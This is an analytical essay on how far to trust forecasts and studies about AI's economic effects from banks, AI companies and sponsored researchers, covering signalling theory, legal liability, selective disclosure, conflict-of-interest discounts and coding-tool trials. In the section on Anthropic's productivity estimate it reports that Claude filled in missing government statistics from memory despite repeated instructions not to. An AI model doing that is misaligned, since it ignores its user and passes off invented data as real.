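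That limit is a quarter of the range of uncertainty, so the importance of a speaker's bias depends on how uncertain the listener is. If everyone already agreed that the effect was between 0.3 and 0.6 points, a bank that wanted people to believe a figure 0.1 points too high could tell them nothing useful. If the effect could be anything from 0 to 5 points, the same bank could send five distinct messages. Interested parties are therefore most worth hearing when independent estimates differ widely, as they still do on AI and growth.

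The bank gains nothing on average from its bias. The fund's estimates still average 0.5, but its typical error is 0.18 when it could have been zero. Wolitzky points out that both sides prefer equilibria that convey more information, so a bank has a selfish reason to let its economists publish forecasts its dealmakers dislike.

Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the original proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, but the theorem stands. Some of these results depend on the details of the model. The limit of 0.25, for example, applies to a single message. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) found in *Straight Talk* that a long back-and-forth conversation conveys more than a single message does when b is between 0.125 and about 0.35. Questioning an interested forecaster can therefore be informative even when the published report isn't.

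Shading the truth is also harder when there are only a few possible answers. A speaker can overstate a growth rate by a tenth of a point, but can't slightly overstate whether a customer renewed a contract. In Wolitzky's version with only a few possible states, a speaker with a small enough bias tells the whole truth, because even the smallest possible lie would distort it more than the speaker wants.

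If a speaker wants the highest possible estimate of AI's impact whatever the truth, as a promoter who plans to sell next week does, listeners can't learn the size of the impact from what the speaker says. But comparisons can be credible. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who has two products and only wants to make a sale. The seller has no reason to lie about which product is better, and naming it raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. Similarly, a consultancy's ranking of the industries that AI will help most may deserve more trust than its estimate of the total. The result is fragile, though, because a consultancy that earns more from banks than from farms has a reason to rank banks first.

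### Lying costs, reputation and opposing speakers

Speakers usually have some reason not to mislead people. An auditor may catch them, falsifying figures takes work, and most people dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) represents such deterrents by adding a penalty for lying to Crawford and Sobel's model, and the penalty rises faster as the lie gets bigger. In the resulting model, almost every speaker exaggerates, but listeners expect it and adjust.

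Suppose, for simplicity, that every bank adds 0.2 to the figure it believes. A fund that hears 0.5 subtracts 0.2 and correctly infers that the bank believes 0.3. If an honest bank believed 0.3 and said so, the fund would still subtract 0.2 and estimate 0.1. Honesty would therefore mislead the fund, so all the banks keep exaggerating even though doing so has some downside for them.

The correction stops working at the top of the scale. If nobody can claim more than 1, every bank that believes 0.8 or more will claim 1, and the fund can only guess 0.9. A reader can therefore correct and use an ordinary number from an industry that exaggerates, but a maximal claim, such as that AI will transform every industry, shows only that the speaker is somewhere near the optimistic end.

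In Kartik's model, speakers exaggerate less when they have more to lose by lying. His example is a broker's analyst, who should exaggerate less the more the job rewards accuracy. Experiments by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) also support the model. Participants could send free messages or destroy some of their own money to show that they meant what they said. They preferred free messages, but when their interests moved further from the listener's, those messages tended to stop being informative, and the senders with the best news started to destroy money. Of the theories compared, Kartik's fitted this behaviour best.

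Reputation also restrains speakers, but less reliably. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Joel Sobel considered a listener who can't tell whether an adviser is a friend or an enemy. An enemy has a reason to give good advice when little is at stake and then mislead the listener when the stakes are high. A bank's accurate quarterly forecasts therefore support its view of a trillion-dollar investment boom less than they seem to. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed in 2006 that reputation can also distort forecasts. Forecasters who want to look well informed stay close to what everyone already expects, while those competing to be the best exaggerate their differences from the consensus. The wish to look well informed could explain why eight of the nine growth forecasts that Karger and colleagues listed were so close together, though the forecasters may also have agreed independently.

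In Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001), a decision-maker consults two experts in turn. Hearing the second always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions and never helps if they are biased in the same direction. If experts with opposite biases can also rebut each other, the decision-maker can learn the whole truth. Someone who has read one underwriter's report on AI should therefore look next for a short seller who has studied the same companies. But the model assumes that both experts know the same facts. A second underwriter with its own survey of customers can still add information, even though its incentives are no better.

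### Does the claim hurt the speaker?

A low estimate from a party that would benefit from a high one is a statement against interest. Goldman Sachs earns money from the AI boom, so its economists' forecast that AI will add only 0.4 percentage points to US growth by 2034 deserves a smaller discount than the bank's 7% figure.

The test is easy to misapply, because a claim can hurt a speaker in one way and help in another. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third. These figures are bad news about profits, but they are also good news about demand if the company rented extra computing power because its customers wanted more than it could supply. A forecaster therefore has to check whether a claim hurts the speaker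 on the quantity being forecast.

A company that admits to a minor weakness may gain more in credibility than it loses in sales, and it can then use that credibility to support a larger claim.

### Is the speaker legally liable?

Under American law, some false statements can lead to expensive lawsuits. The Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue a company over a material falsehood or omission in the document it files to register shares for sale, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can also sue the underwriters, who, to avoid liability, must show that they investigated with reasonable care.

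Companies are harder to sue over forecasts than over statements of fact. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 shields a listed company's forward-looking statements if the company attaches meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that it knew the statements were false. This shield doesn't cover initial public offerings, but courts may still reject a lawsuit over an offering's forecast if it came with specific warnings, and people usually aren't liable for mistaken opinions they sincerely held. The legal risk of making a false claim is therefore highest for an audited revenue figure in a prospectus, lower for a forecast in a prospectus, lower still for a forecast on a listed company's earnings call, and almost zero for an executive's interview about the future of the whole economy.

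Goldman Sachs heads the list of underwriters on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which registered the company's shares. The bank therefore risks legal liability if the document is false, a risk it did not take with its 2023 estimate of 7%. The cover also states that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate. The commission's staff review and comment on such filings but don't vouch for them, so much of the legal pressure to be accurate comes from the threat of lawsuits.

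Investors may sue a company whose prospectus left out a risk, but they have little reason to sue over a listed risk that never materialised. Adding a warning therefore carries little legal risk, and companies have an incentive to include every one their lawyers can think of. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that Anthropic could discuss existential risk for five years with little consequence, and that a prospectus is different because the company is liable for what it contains. That argument holds for reassurances in a prospectus, but not for warnings.

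Long lists of risks are normal, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic's list is unusually long, at 69,800 words compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400 words. The length alone is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is.

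It is more useful to compare the filing with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has told the public. *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025) and *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) report his public forecasts, and the latter also quotes the filing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) describes how the filing deals with jobs.

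| Subject | Amodei in public | Anthropic's share filing |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (2025) | Job displacement is among the harms that could become a cost to Anthropic |
| Catastrophe | A 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Software | AI might do almost all coding within a year (March 2025) | Anthropic's models write "a large and growing share" of its code |

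Amodei's public forecasts include numbers, and two include dates. The corresponding passages in the filing include neither. This may be because Amodei overstates things in interviews, or because securities lawyers delete any forecast that the law doesn't require, especially in an initial offering, where the 1995 shield doesn't apply. Either would produce the same filing, so the missing numbers are only weak evidence against the forecasts.

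Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety, read Anthropic's filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and concluded that the company was playing down the danger and trying to sound normal. Mowshowitz also found that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company that wanted only to sound normal would have left that out, so the disclosure deserves more weight than the same idea in an interview, although even a sincere plan may never happen.

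A prospectus is also a poor guide to effects on people other than investors. Chakravorti, who runs a register of such harms, found that the filing mentions over-reliance on AI once and never mentions workers losing their skills. He adds that people can oversell AI's productivity benefits if they ignore the cost of checking its work. That cost would reduce GDP gains even if it didn't hurt Anthropic's shareholders, so its absence from a prospectus is no evidence that it is small.

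### Has the speaker spent money on it?

Few companies have backed their own predictions on the scale that Anthropic has. It has committed to $895.4 billion of computing costs, according to Rijo. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue.

Spending is evidence only for claims that must be true for it to pay off. Anthropic's spending commitments will pay off only if customers pay it far more than they do now, so they are good evidence that the company expects its revenue to grow several times over. They are weaker evidence for a large gain in national productivity, because customers can overestimate a tool for years, and a firm that uses AI to take business from a competitor may add nothing to GDP. They are almost no evidence about job losses, since Anthropic could earn the same revenue from software that helps workers as from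 software that replaces them.

A company may also spend heavily on a project that it believes will probably fail, because the return would be large if it succeeded. A project with a 20% chance of returning ten times its cost, and otherwise nothing, returns twice its cost on average. A laboratory may also buy computing power mainly to avoid falling behind its rivals.

It also matters whose money is at risk. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, less than a sixth of the commitments. The company will have to pay the rest from future revenue or new investment, and its suppliers will share the losses if neither comes. An executive who stakes personal savings on a forecast provides better evidence than one who commits a company's future income. The cover of Anthropic's filing shows that some shareholders planned to sell in the offering, but this is weak evidence of what they expect,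 because people with most of their wealth in one company have good reasons to sell even if they think the price will rise.

### Does it give a date and a measurable outcome?

People face no penalty for getting a claim wrong if nobody will check it. *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking* (Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao, 2026) used data from 2007 to 2025 to compare forecasts that the same analysts issued on the same day about the same companies. The analysts revised their earnings forecasts too little and their capital spending forecasts too much.

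The researchers' explanation is that earnings figures arrive soon, everyone checks them, and analysts' careers depend on them. Capital spending figures take longer to arrive and matter less to an analyst's reputation, so wishful thinking about them does the analyst less harm. As this explanation predicts, overreaction was stronger in longer-range forecasts and among more experienced analysts. Overreaction also makes forecasts fall too far after bad news, so it isn't the same as optimism. But most news in a boom is good, so forecasts of AI spending several years ahead are likely to be too high.

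A claim can have a number and a date and still be hard to check. Amodei's job forecast runs to 2030, but no official statistic counts "entry-level white-collar jobs", and he could mean either total jobs lost or jobs lost minus new ones. A forecaster who wants to use the claim should choose a definition now, before anyone knows which one would make it come true.

| Claim | Against the speaker's interest? | Legal liability | Does spending back it? | Date and measure |
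|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs: AI raises world GDP by 7% | No | Very little | No, the bank earns fees either way | Ten years, but no start date |
| Goldman Sachs: AI adds 0.4 points to US growth by 2034 | Somewhat | Very little | No | Yes |
| UBS: AI capital spending of about $1.2 trillion in 2027 | No | Very little | Partly, but the money is its clients' | Yes |
| Anthropic: operating loss of $567 million | Yes on profits, perhaps not on demand | High | Not a forecast | Yes |
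| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone in five years | Disputed | Very little | Hardly | A date, but no agreed measure |

### When laboratory leaders forecast job losses

People disagree about whether Amodei's forecast helps or hurts his company. A listener should give it more weight if it hurts the company, because he then has a financial reason not to make it, and should discount it like an advertisement if it helps.

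There is good evidence that the forecast hurts Anthropic. According to Albergotti, it upset the Trump administration while the company was already in trouble with officials for opposing a ban on state AI laws. It also gives the public a reason to dislike the company and legislators a reason to tax it. Anthropic's lawyers seem to agree that candour is risky, since Chakravorti quotes the filing's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Nolan traces the government's later ban on Anthropic's products to the company's refusal to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which had nothing to do with jobs, so the ban should not be counted as harm from the forecast.

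The case for self-interest is just as easy to make. Telling employers that a product can do half of their junior office work is a sales pitch, and investors hear it too. Albergotti reports that unnamed critics accuse Anthropic of using AI safety and regulation to consolidate power and raise its valuation. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of spreading fear to bring about regulation that would hurt smaller firms. Sacks had his own stake, as a technology investor and the spokesman for a policy of light regulation. His charge was also about Anthropic's warnings in general, and it fits the warnings about job losses less well. Those would more naturally lead to taxes on AI or aid for workers than to safety rules, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

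When Anthropic launched a research programme with 20 to 50 grants of up to $50,000 each, Sarah Heck, its head of policy programmes, said the company wanted more people to study the problem. The grants total at most $2.5 million. A sincere company and one that wanted good publicity could both afford that, so the spending doesn't help much in telling them apart.

OpenAI sells much the same product but has taken the opposite position. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told an interviewer in June 2025, "We’ve seen no evidence of this". The following April, OpenAI's economists put only 18% of US jobs at relatively higher risk in the near term, as Kollmeyer reported in *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*. If forecasting mass job losses were obviously good for sales, OpenAI would presumably do it too. But Lightcap was describing what had happened so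 far and Amodei was predicting what would happen by 2030, so they could both be right.

A forecaster can check the two readings of Amodei's forecast against his behaviour. If the job warnings were an advertisement to investors, they should be strongest when investors are the audience. They are weaker in the share filing, which counts somewhat against that reading, though the lawyers may have insisted. TensorFeed, an AI news site, reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both retreated from their job warnings as their companies prepared to sell shares. It attributes the change to the habits of public companies, not to new evidence about jobs. If that's right, the two executives adjusted at least one version of their message to suit their audience, but that doesn't show which version they believed. Anyone quoting the 50% forecast should give its date, 2025, and check whether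 Amodei still holds it before presenting it as his current view.

It is easier to tell which way selection biases a forecast than which way incentives do. Anthropic's founders and the economists who later joined them probably expected more from AI than most equally well-informed people did. That expectation raises their forecasts of job losses, whether the warnings help or hurt the company.

A forecaster who can't tell which way a stake biases a claim can still correct for it by weighting both possibilities. Suppose the forecaster sees a 60% chance that Amodei's forecast is self-promotion and runs 20 percentage points too high, so that the true figure is 30%, and a 40% chance that he is holding back and the true figure is 55%. The corrected claim is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 55 = 40%. These inputs are invented, and someone who trusted Anthropic more would get a higher answer. The gap between the two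 readings also adds about 12 points of standard deviation to the forecaster's uncertainty, so the claim should move the baseline less than one whose bias has a known direction.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree in public about the scale of job losses from AI, but they point to some of the same jobs. OpenAI's economists rated administrative support, data entry, bookkeeping and editing among the jobs most at risk, and many of these are entry-level office jobs. Anyone can start by checking the jobs both companies point to in employment statistics that neither controls.

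## Research that the interested party pays for, controls or selects

When a company backs a claim with a study, readers have something to check, so inventing results would be risky. But the company can still choose which questions to study, which results to publish and who may see the data, and those choices can mislead readers even if every published number is true. Publishing only the helpful findings is selective disclosure, and correcting for it requires asking what is missing.

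### What a company's silence means

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that selective disclosure should fail. Suppose every vendor of AI assistants has measured how much its product raises customers' output, and customers know this. The gain is equally likely to be any value from 0% to 30%. A vendor can publish its result or keep it private, but can't fake it.

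If every vendor kept quiet, customers would expect the average gain of 15% from each of them, so vendors with more than 15% would publish. Customers would then know that the silent vendors had gains between 0% and 15% and expect 7.5% from them, so those above 7.5% would publish too. This would repeat until only a vendor with a gain of zero would lose nothing by staying silent.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this argument fails if customers can't tell whether there is a result to publish. Suppose one vendor in four never ran a test and can't prove it. A vendor that measured a gain of 6% can then pass as untested. In equilibrium, vendors publish only gains above 10%. Half of the silent vendors are untested, with an average gain of 15%, and half are hiding a gain that averages 5%. Customers therefore expect 10% from a silent vendor, which is why 10% is the cut-off. If only one vendor in a hundred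 had no test, the cut-off would fall to about 2.7%. Bad results are much harder to hide once the public knows that a study took place.

In practice people also read too little into silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one player had private information and could reveal or withhold it before another player acted. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the other player to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many uninformed players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback.

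Readers of AI research rarely get that feedback, because they don't find out what a company left unpublished. In Dye's version of the example, customers who inferred nothing from a vendor's silence would expect 15% from a silent vendor. Vendors would then hide any figure below 15%, and customers would overestimate the silent vendors' products by 4.5 points on average. An article on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

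### When a company publishes its best trial

Suppose a vendor runs five pilots of a product that truly raises output by 10%, and publishes only the best result. Chance differences in staff, tasks and timing spread the results around 10%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If the results are normally distributed, the highest of the five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected published gain is 10 + 1.16 × 8, or about 19%.

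| Pilots run | Expected best result if the true gain is 10% | Expected best result if the true gain is 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 19% | 9% |
| 10 | 22% | 12% |
| 20 | 25% | 15% |

A reader needs to know how many pilots there were to correct the 19% figure. If there were five, the reader can subtract 9 points. If the number is unknown, 19% could be the result of the only pilot of an excellent product or the best result from twenty pilots of a product that adds 4%. Larger pilots reduce the problem. If each had enough workers to halve the scatter to 4 points, the best of five would average less than 15%.

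This can happen even if nobody hides anything. If five vendors each run one pilot and publish it, and newspapers cover only the most impressive, readers get the same inflated number. Some of the variation in results may also be real, because a product can suit call centres better than law firms. In that case 19% may be right for the customer in the pilot but still too high for the economy.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish about jobs

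AI laboratories hold detailed data on how people use their products, and outsiders often can't tell what the companies' economists have found in it. In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research that made AI look bad. Tom Cunningham, who compiled the list of growth forecasts, had left the company's economic research team in September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), he wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one colleague also left. Cunningham now works on measuring AI capabilities, according to his profile at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

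OpenAI denied the accusation. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that a company putting AI into the world must "take agency for the outcomes". He may have meant that OpenAI should fix the problems its economists find, but his words could also justify withholding a finding until the company has an answer to it.

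Much of WIRED's account comes from unnamed sources, although its reporters saw Kwon's message. Friedlander's reply doesn't settle the matter, since a team can publish more papers than before and still withhold the worst results. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that Chatterji reports to the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, who is best known for damage control. This puts the research under someone whose job is to protect the company's reputation, though it doesn't prove censorship. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research until October 2024, had also complained that it was hard to publish on everything he cared about. He blamed the number of people who scrutinised the company's output, which suggests caution more than a financial motive.

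OpenAI publishes at least some of its research on the subject, including its economists' April 2026 estimate of the jobs at higher risk. But a reader should still treat the team's flattering findings, such as that AI saves workers 40 to 60 minutes a day, as the best of an unknown number of results.

Anthropic has tried to reassure readers by choosing its method early. In March 2026 it published a way of measuring AI's effect on employment, "before meaningful effects have emerged", and said it would repeat the analysis periodically. Its economists estimate how much of each occupation's work people already do with Claude. Tasks that Claude automates get full weight, and tasks where it only assists get half. They then use a US government survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30% who have no exposure.

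They found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers since late 2022. They also found that people aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, though this result was barely statistically significant. They estimate that their method can detect a gap in unemployment of about one percentage point.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argues that committing to a method in advance makes it impossible to hide bad results, according to Soumaya Keynes (2026) in *هل يسقط الاقتصاديون في فخ «المال والبيانات»؟*, the Arabic version of a *Financial Times* column. That claim is too strong. The commitment makes it harder for the economists to try ten methods and publish the most reassuring one, but it doesn't oblige them to publish at all, because it promises updates only "periodically", with no dates. If Anthropic had promised an update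 every March, readers could treat a missing one as bad news.

Anthropic's usage data also determine which jobs count as exposed, and the company will revise those data over time. Outsiders can check the unemployment figures, which come from a public survey. Whatever the company commits to, the comparison would not detect a rise in unemployment that AI caused equally in every occupation.

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 McCrory published an essay arguing that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, despite Amodei's repeated warnings. This is some evidence that McCrory's team at Anthropic is free to contradict its chief executive. But the finding would also have reassured customers and legislators four months before Anthropic sold its shares, so it isn't clearly against the company's interest.

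Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, went further on a podcast in June, saying that the law should eventually require laboratories to disclose what they find (The Transcript Desk, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*). A legal duty to report specified tests would solve Dye's problem, because everyone would know that the results existed.

Disclosure rules can't help with studies that nobody carries out. Keynes asks why a laboratory would publicise research showing that its products make work less valuable or more exhausting. She cites a study which found that European papers using data from digital platforms focused disproportionately on effects on consumers rather than on subjects such as workers' rights. Even if each of those papers is correct, the literature as a whole could be lopsided.

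The economists she interviewed were cautiously optimistic. One thought grants from companies such as OpenAI were too small to make leading academics change or bury their results. Many economists at AI laboratories also have university posts to return to and reputations to protect. OpenAI's economists in residence, for example, work there part-time and lead their own projects. But access to data may be worth far more to an academic than a grant.

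### How much readers discount a conflict of interest

Readers seem to agree that control of the data matters more than money. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, surveyed 1,246 academic economists and 1,280 members of the American public in the autumn of 2023. Each person read nine imaginary findings, seven in economics and two in science, and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned a detail about the author or the data, such as a consulting fee, and said how it changed their trust. The researchers varied these details at random to measure the effect of each.

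Learning of a conflict reduced trust by 28% on average. This understates how little readers value conflicted work, because they suspected some conflicts before anyone told them. The researchers correct for this with a formula:

discount = r / (1 − λ(1 − r))

Here r is the fall in trust and λ is the share of papers that readers expect to have a conflict. The researchers found a potential conflict in 39% of the articles that the *American Economic Review* published from 2019 to 2023. The average discount is therefore 0.28 / (1 − 0.39 × 0.72), or 39%, so readers value a paper with a conflict at 61% of an otherwise identical paper without one.

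| What readers learned | Change in trust | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| The data owner could review the results and block them | −52% | 58% |
| The author was seeking a seat on a company's board | −42% | 47% |
| An interested company paid the author a consulting fee | −40% | 41% |
| An interested company gave the author a research grant | −34% | 35% |
| An interested company supplied private data | −20% | 24% |
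| The author had written a book supporting the same conclusion | −12% | 13% |
| The data owner had waived its right to review the results | +12% | None |

The 58% discount may be slightly too high because it assumes that 23% of papers give a data owner the right to review results. The researchers found explicit review rights in 4.5% of papers, and using that figure would make the discount 53%, still the largest in the table. When the owner waived the right to review, trust rose by about a fifth among economists and hardly at all among the public.

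The size of a payment made little difference. A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced trust by 37%, and a fee of $1 million reduced it by 44%. Barrios and colleagues think this fits motivated belief better than the idea that researchers sell their conclusions. Economists were also more forgiving of conflicts in their own field. When an author had received $1 million from a trading firm, trust fell by 36% among specialists in industrial competition but only 15% among specialists in finance. When the conflict concerned a supermarket merger, trust fell more among the finance specialists.

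The researchers counted "somewhat undermines my trust" as a fall of 20% and "seriously undermines" as 50%, and other values would have raised or lowered every discount. Only 18% of the leading economists they contacted replied, and only 8% of the others did. One of the researchers, Luigi Zingales, had argued since 2013 that business interests influence economists, so the paper has a mild version of the conflict in the table's sixth row.

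A more basic limit is that the survey measures how much readers distrust a study whose data owner can block publication, not how wrong such studies are.

### How biased sponsored research has been

Barrios and colleagues therefore compared their discounts with evidence of actual bias. One comparison uses research on quantitative easing, the policy of buying bonds to stimulate the economy. Every paper with a central bank employee among its authors found a significant effect on output, while only half of the other papers did. The peak effect was also about two and a half times as large in the central bank papers. In separate research, estimates of the fiscal multiplier, the extra output from each unit of public spending, were 33% larger in government-funded studies than in unfunded ones.

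According to the researchers' model, a reader who knew the record on bond buying should trust a paper 16% less on learning that a central banker wrote it. In the most similar case in the survey, readers' trust fell by 14.5%, which is about right if bias explains the whole gap between the two groups of papers. Some of the gap may come from central bankers having better data.

Medicine has far more evidence. Researchers combined 53 articles on whether studies with industry funding, or with authors who had financial ties to industry, favour the company's product more often than independent studies do. They describe studies with these ties as 1.4 times more likely on average to favour the product, but 1.4 is a ratio of odds, so the difference in probability is smaller. If half of independent studies favour a product, 58% of those with industry ties do.

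| Type of study | Odds ratio | Conflicted studies that favour the product, if half of independent ones do |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 1.26 | 56% |
| Reviews that combine other studies | 1.37 | 58% |
| Cost-effectiveness studies | 2.09 | 68% |
| Observational studies | 22.4 | 96% |

In an observational study, which compares people who happened to use a product with people who didn't, researchers have many choices about whom to compare and what to adjust for. In a randomised trial, they assign the product at random, and a protocol registered in advance fixes most of the other choices. The most extreme observational results came from research on smoking and indoor tanning, so a ratio of 22 is probably too high for AI.

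The figure for randomised trials looks too low. One study of antidepressants carries about four-fifths of the weight in that average because its odds ratio of 1.07 has a very narrow margin of error. But a ratio so close to 1 doesn't fit the counts listed beside it, in which 13 of 20 industry-funded trials favoured the drug and none of the 6 others did. Without that study, the average odds ratio is about 3, and 75% of conflicted trials would favour the product instead of 56%. Randomisation still seems to reduce the sponsor's influence a great deal, but it doesn't eliminate it.

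Companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work, and they are often right, so bias doesn't explain all of this gap either.

### From bias to the probability that a finding is true

Barrios and colleagues base their model on a formula that John Ioannidis, a medical researcher, published in 2005. It gives the probability that a positive finding is true:

P = [(1 − β)π + βπu] / [(1 − β)π + βπu + (α + (1 − α)u)(1 − π)]

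The prior π is the probability, before anyone tests the claim, that it is true. Power, 1 − β, is the chance that a study detects a real effect, and α is the chance that an unbiased study finds an effect when there is none. The bias term u is the share of studies that should have found nothing but report a positive result.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims, 300 of them true (π = 0.3), with a power of 0.8 and a significance level of 0.05. Without bias, they detect 240 of the 300 real effects and get false positives for 35 of the 700 false claims. So 240 of the 275 positive findings, or 87%, are true.

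If u is 0.3, one of the values Ioannidis used, 18 of the 60 real effects that the studies missed become positive findings, and so do about 200 of the 665 false claims that the studies had correctly rejected. There are then 258 true findings and about 235 false ones, so the probability that a positive finding is true is only 52%. Bias has cut that probability by 40%, which is almost the same as the survey's average discount, but this is a coincidence because the 0.3 is an assumption. With u at 0.1, the probability would be 71%.

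How much bias matters also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand. If 700 of the 1,000 claims were true, the same bias of 0.3 would lower the probability only from 97% to 86%. A sponsored study with a surprising result should therefore be discounted more than one that confirms what independent evidence already suggested. The formula treats a claim as either true or false, so it can help someone judge whether an AI tool works at all, but not whether its effect is 10% or 20%.

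### Trials of AI coding tools

There are enough randomised trials of AI in programming to compare those that vendors helped run with an independent one. Their results are in different units, so the last column below converts them all to output per hour.

| Trial | Who ran it | Published result | Change in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, published in 2023 | Mostly GitHub and Microsoft staff | 55.8% less time | +126% |
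| GitHub Copilot at three companies | Microsoft and university researchers | 26% more tasks completed | +26%, if hours stayed the same |
| Early 2025 tools | METR | 19% more time | −16% |
| Late 2025 tools, returning programmers | METR | 18% less time | +22% |
| Late 2025 tools, new programmers | METR | 4% less time | +4% |

The first two rows suggest that a vendor's involvement isn't enough to show that a result is exaggerated. Microsoft employees helped run both trials, and the second result is about a fifth of the first. In the first trial, the task for 95 freelance programmers was to write a simple web server from scratch. In the second, a random selection of nearly 5,000 developers received the tool, and researchers counted the tasks they completed in their normal jobs. The choice of task probably explains more of the difference than the sponsor's identity, although a sponsor has an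 incentive to choose a task that suits its product.

At the other extreme, 16 experienced programmers in METR's first trial did 246 tasks on large projects they already knew well, where an assistant had less to offer. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time. They worked more slowly with it, but afterward still believed it had saved them 20%. Surveys of how much time workers think AI saves them may therefore be badly wrong, even if nobody has a reason to lie.

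Independent trials have selection problems too. In METR's second round, reported in February 2026, some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thought its estimates were probably too low as a result, and the margins of error for both groups included zero effect. The tools in all these trials are also well behind those of December 2026. The trials are now better evidence of how much study design matters than of what AI adds to programming today.

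Uncontrolled comparisons produce much larger numbers. Clark said on the podcast that Anthropic's engineers were writing about eight times as much code in 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. He also said the extra code had broken the company's system for merging changes, and that all the engineers had to work on repairing it. The increase is strong evidence that work at Anthropic has changed, but it doesn't show that the engineers produce eight times as much value.

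### Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations

Anthropic's productivity estimate of 1.8 percentage points a year comes from its own customers' use of Claude. Its researchers took 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would take a person with and without its help. They then used Hulten's theorem, as Acemoglu did, to add up the savings across the economy.

The company owns the conversations, its product estimates the savings, and there is no control group. People also tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well. In The Transcript Desk's transcript, McCrory gives an example of what such an estimate can miss. He asked Claude to download government statistics for research, and when it couldn't get the figures from before 2019, it filled them in from memory, although he had told it several times not to. An economist without his experience might not have noticed,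 and the estimate should account for the time he spent checking.

Anthropic's economists corrected part of this problem in January 2026, when they reported that allowing for tasks at which Claude fails lowers the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points a year. That is the better figure to start from, though McCrory still quoted 1.8 in June. He also volunteered that total factor productivity indicated the opposite, and called the evidence of a productivity effect in official statistics only suggestive. These remarks are a reason to trust him more, but they don't make the conversation data more representative.

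### Questions to ask of any study

- Who held the data? If a company decides who may analyse it, look for someone who has reproduced the result without needing the company's permission. Anyone can do this with the unemployment figures Anthropic uses, but not with its conversations.
- Who could block publication? If the paper doesn't mention it, ask the authors. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, 78% of economists said their own past disclosures had been adequate, but only 2% gave an unqualified yes when the question was about economists in general.
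- Did the researchers register the study before they saw the results? A register shows how many trials a company started, which a reader needs to know to correct for the best of five. A promised publication date is also valuable, because readers will notice if it passes.
- Was it randomised, and on what tasks? A vendor's randomised trial can be better evidence than an independent survey of users, since METR's programmers were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower. But the trial only measures the gain on the tasks that the vendor chose.

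## What stock analysts show about the size and form of bias

Most of the economic effects that banks and AI laboratories predict are not due yet, so the errors in their forecasts are still hard to measure. Stock analysts have a much longer record. A sell-side analyst works for a bank or broker and publishes opinions on companies whose shares the firm trades and whose share offerings it may manage. Databases record each opinion with its date, analyst and employer. The companies later report their profits, and public filings show which banks they hired. Researchers can therefore compare two analysts who followed the same company at the same time, only one of whom worked for a bank that had earned fees from it.

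### What analysts publish and who pays for it

Analysts publish four main things:

- a recommendation, on a scale from "strong buy" to "strong sell"
- a target price for the share, usually 12 months ahead
- a forecast of earnings per share for the next quarter or year
- a forecast of long-term growth, meaning how fast earnings will rise each year over the next three to five years.

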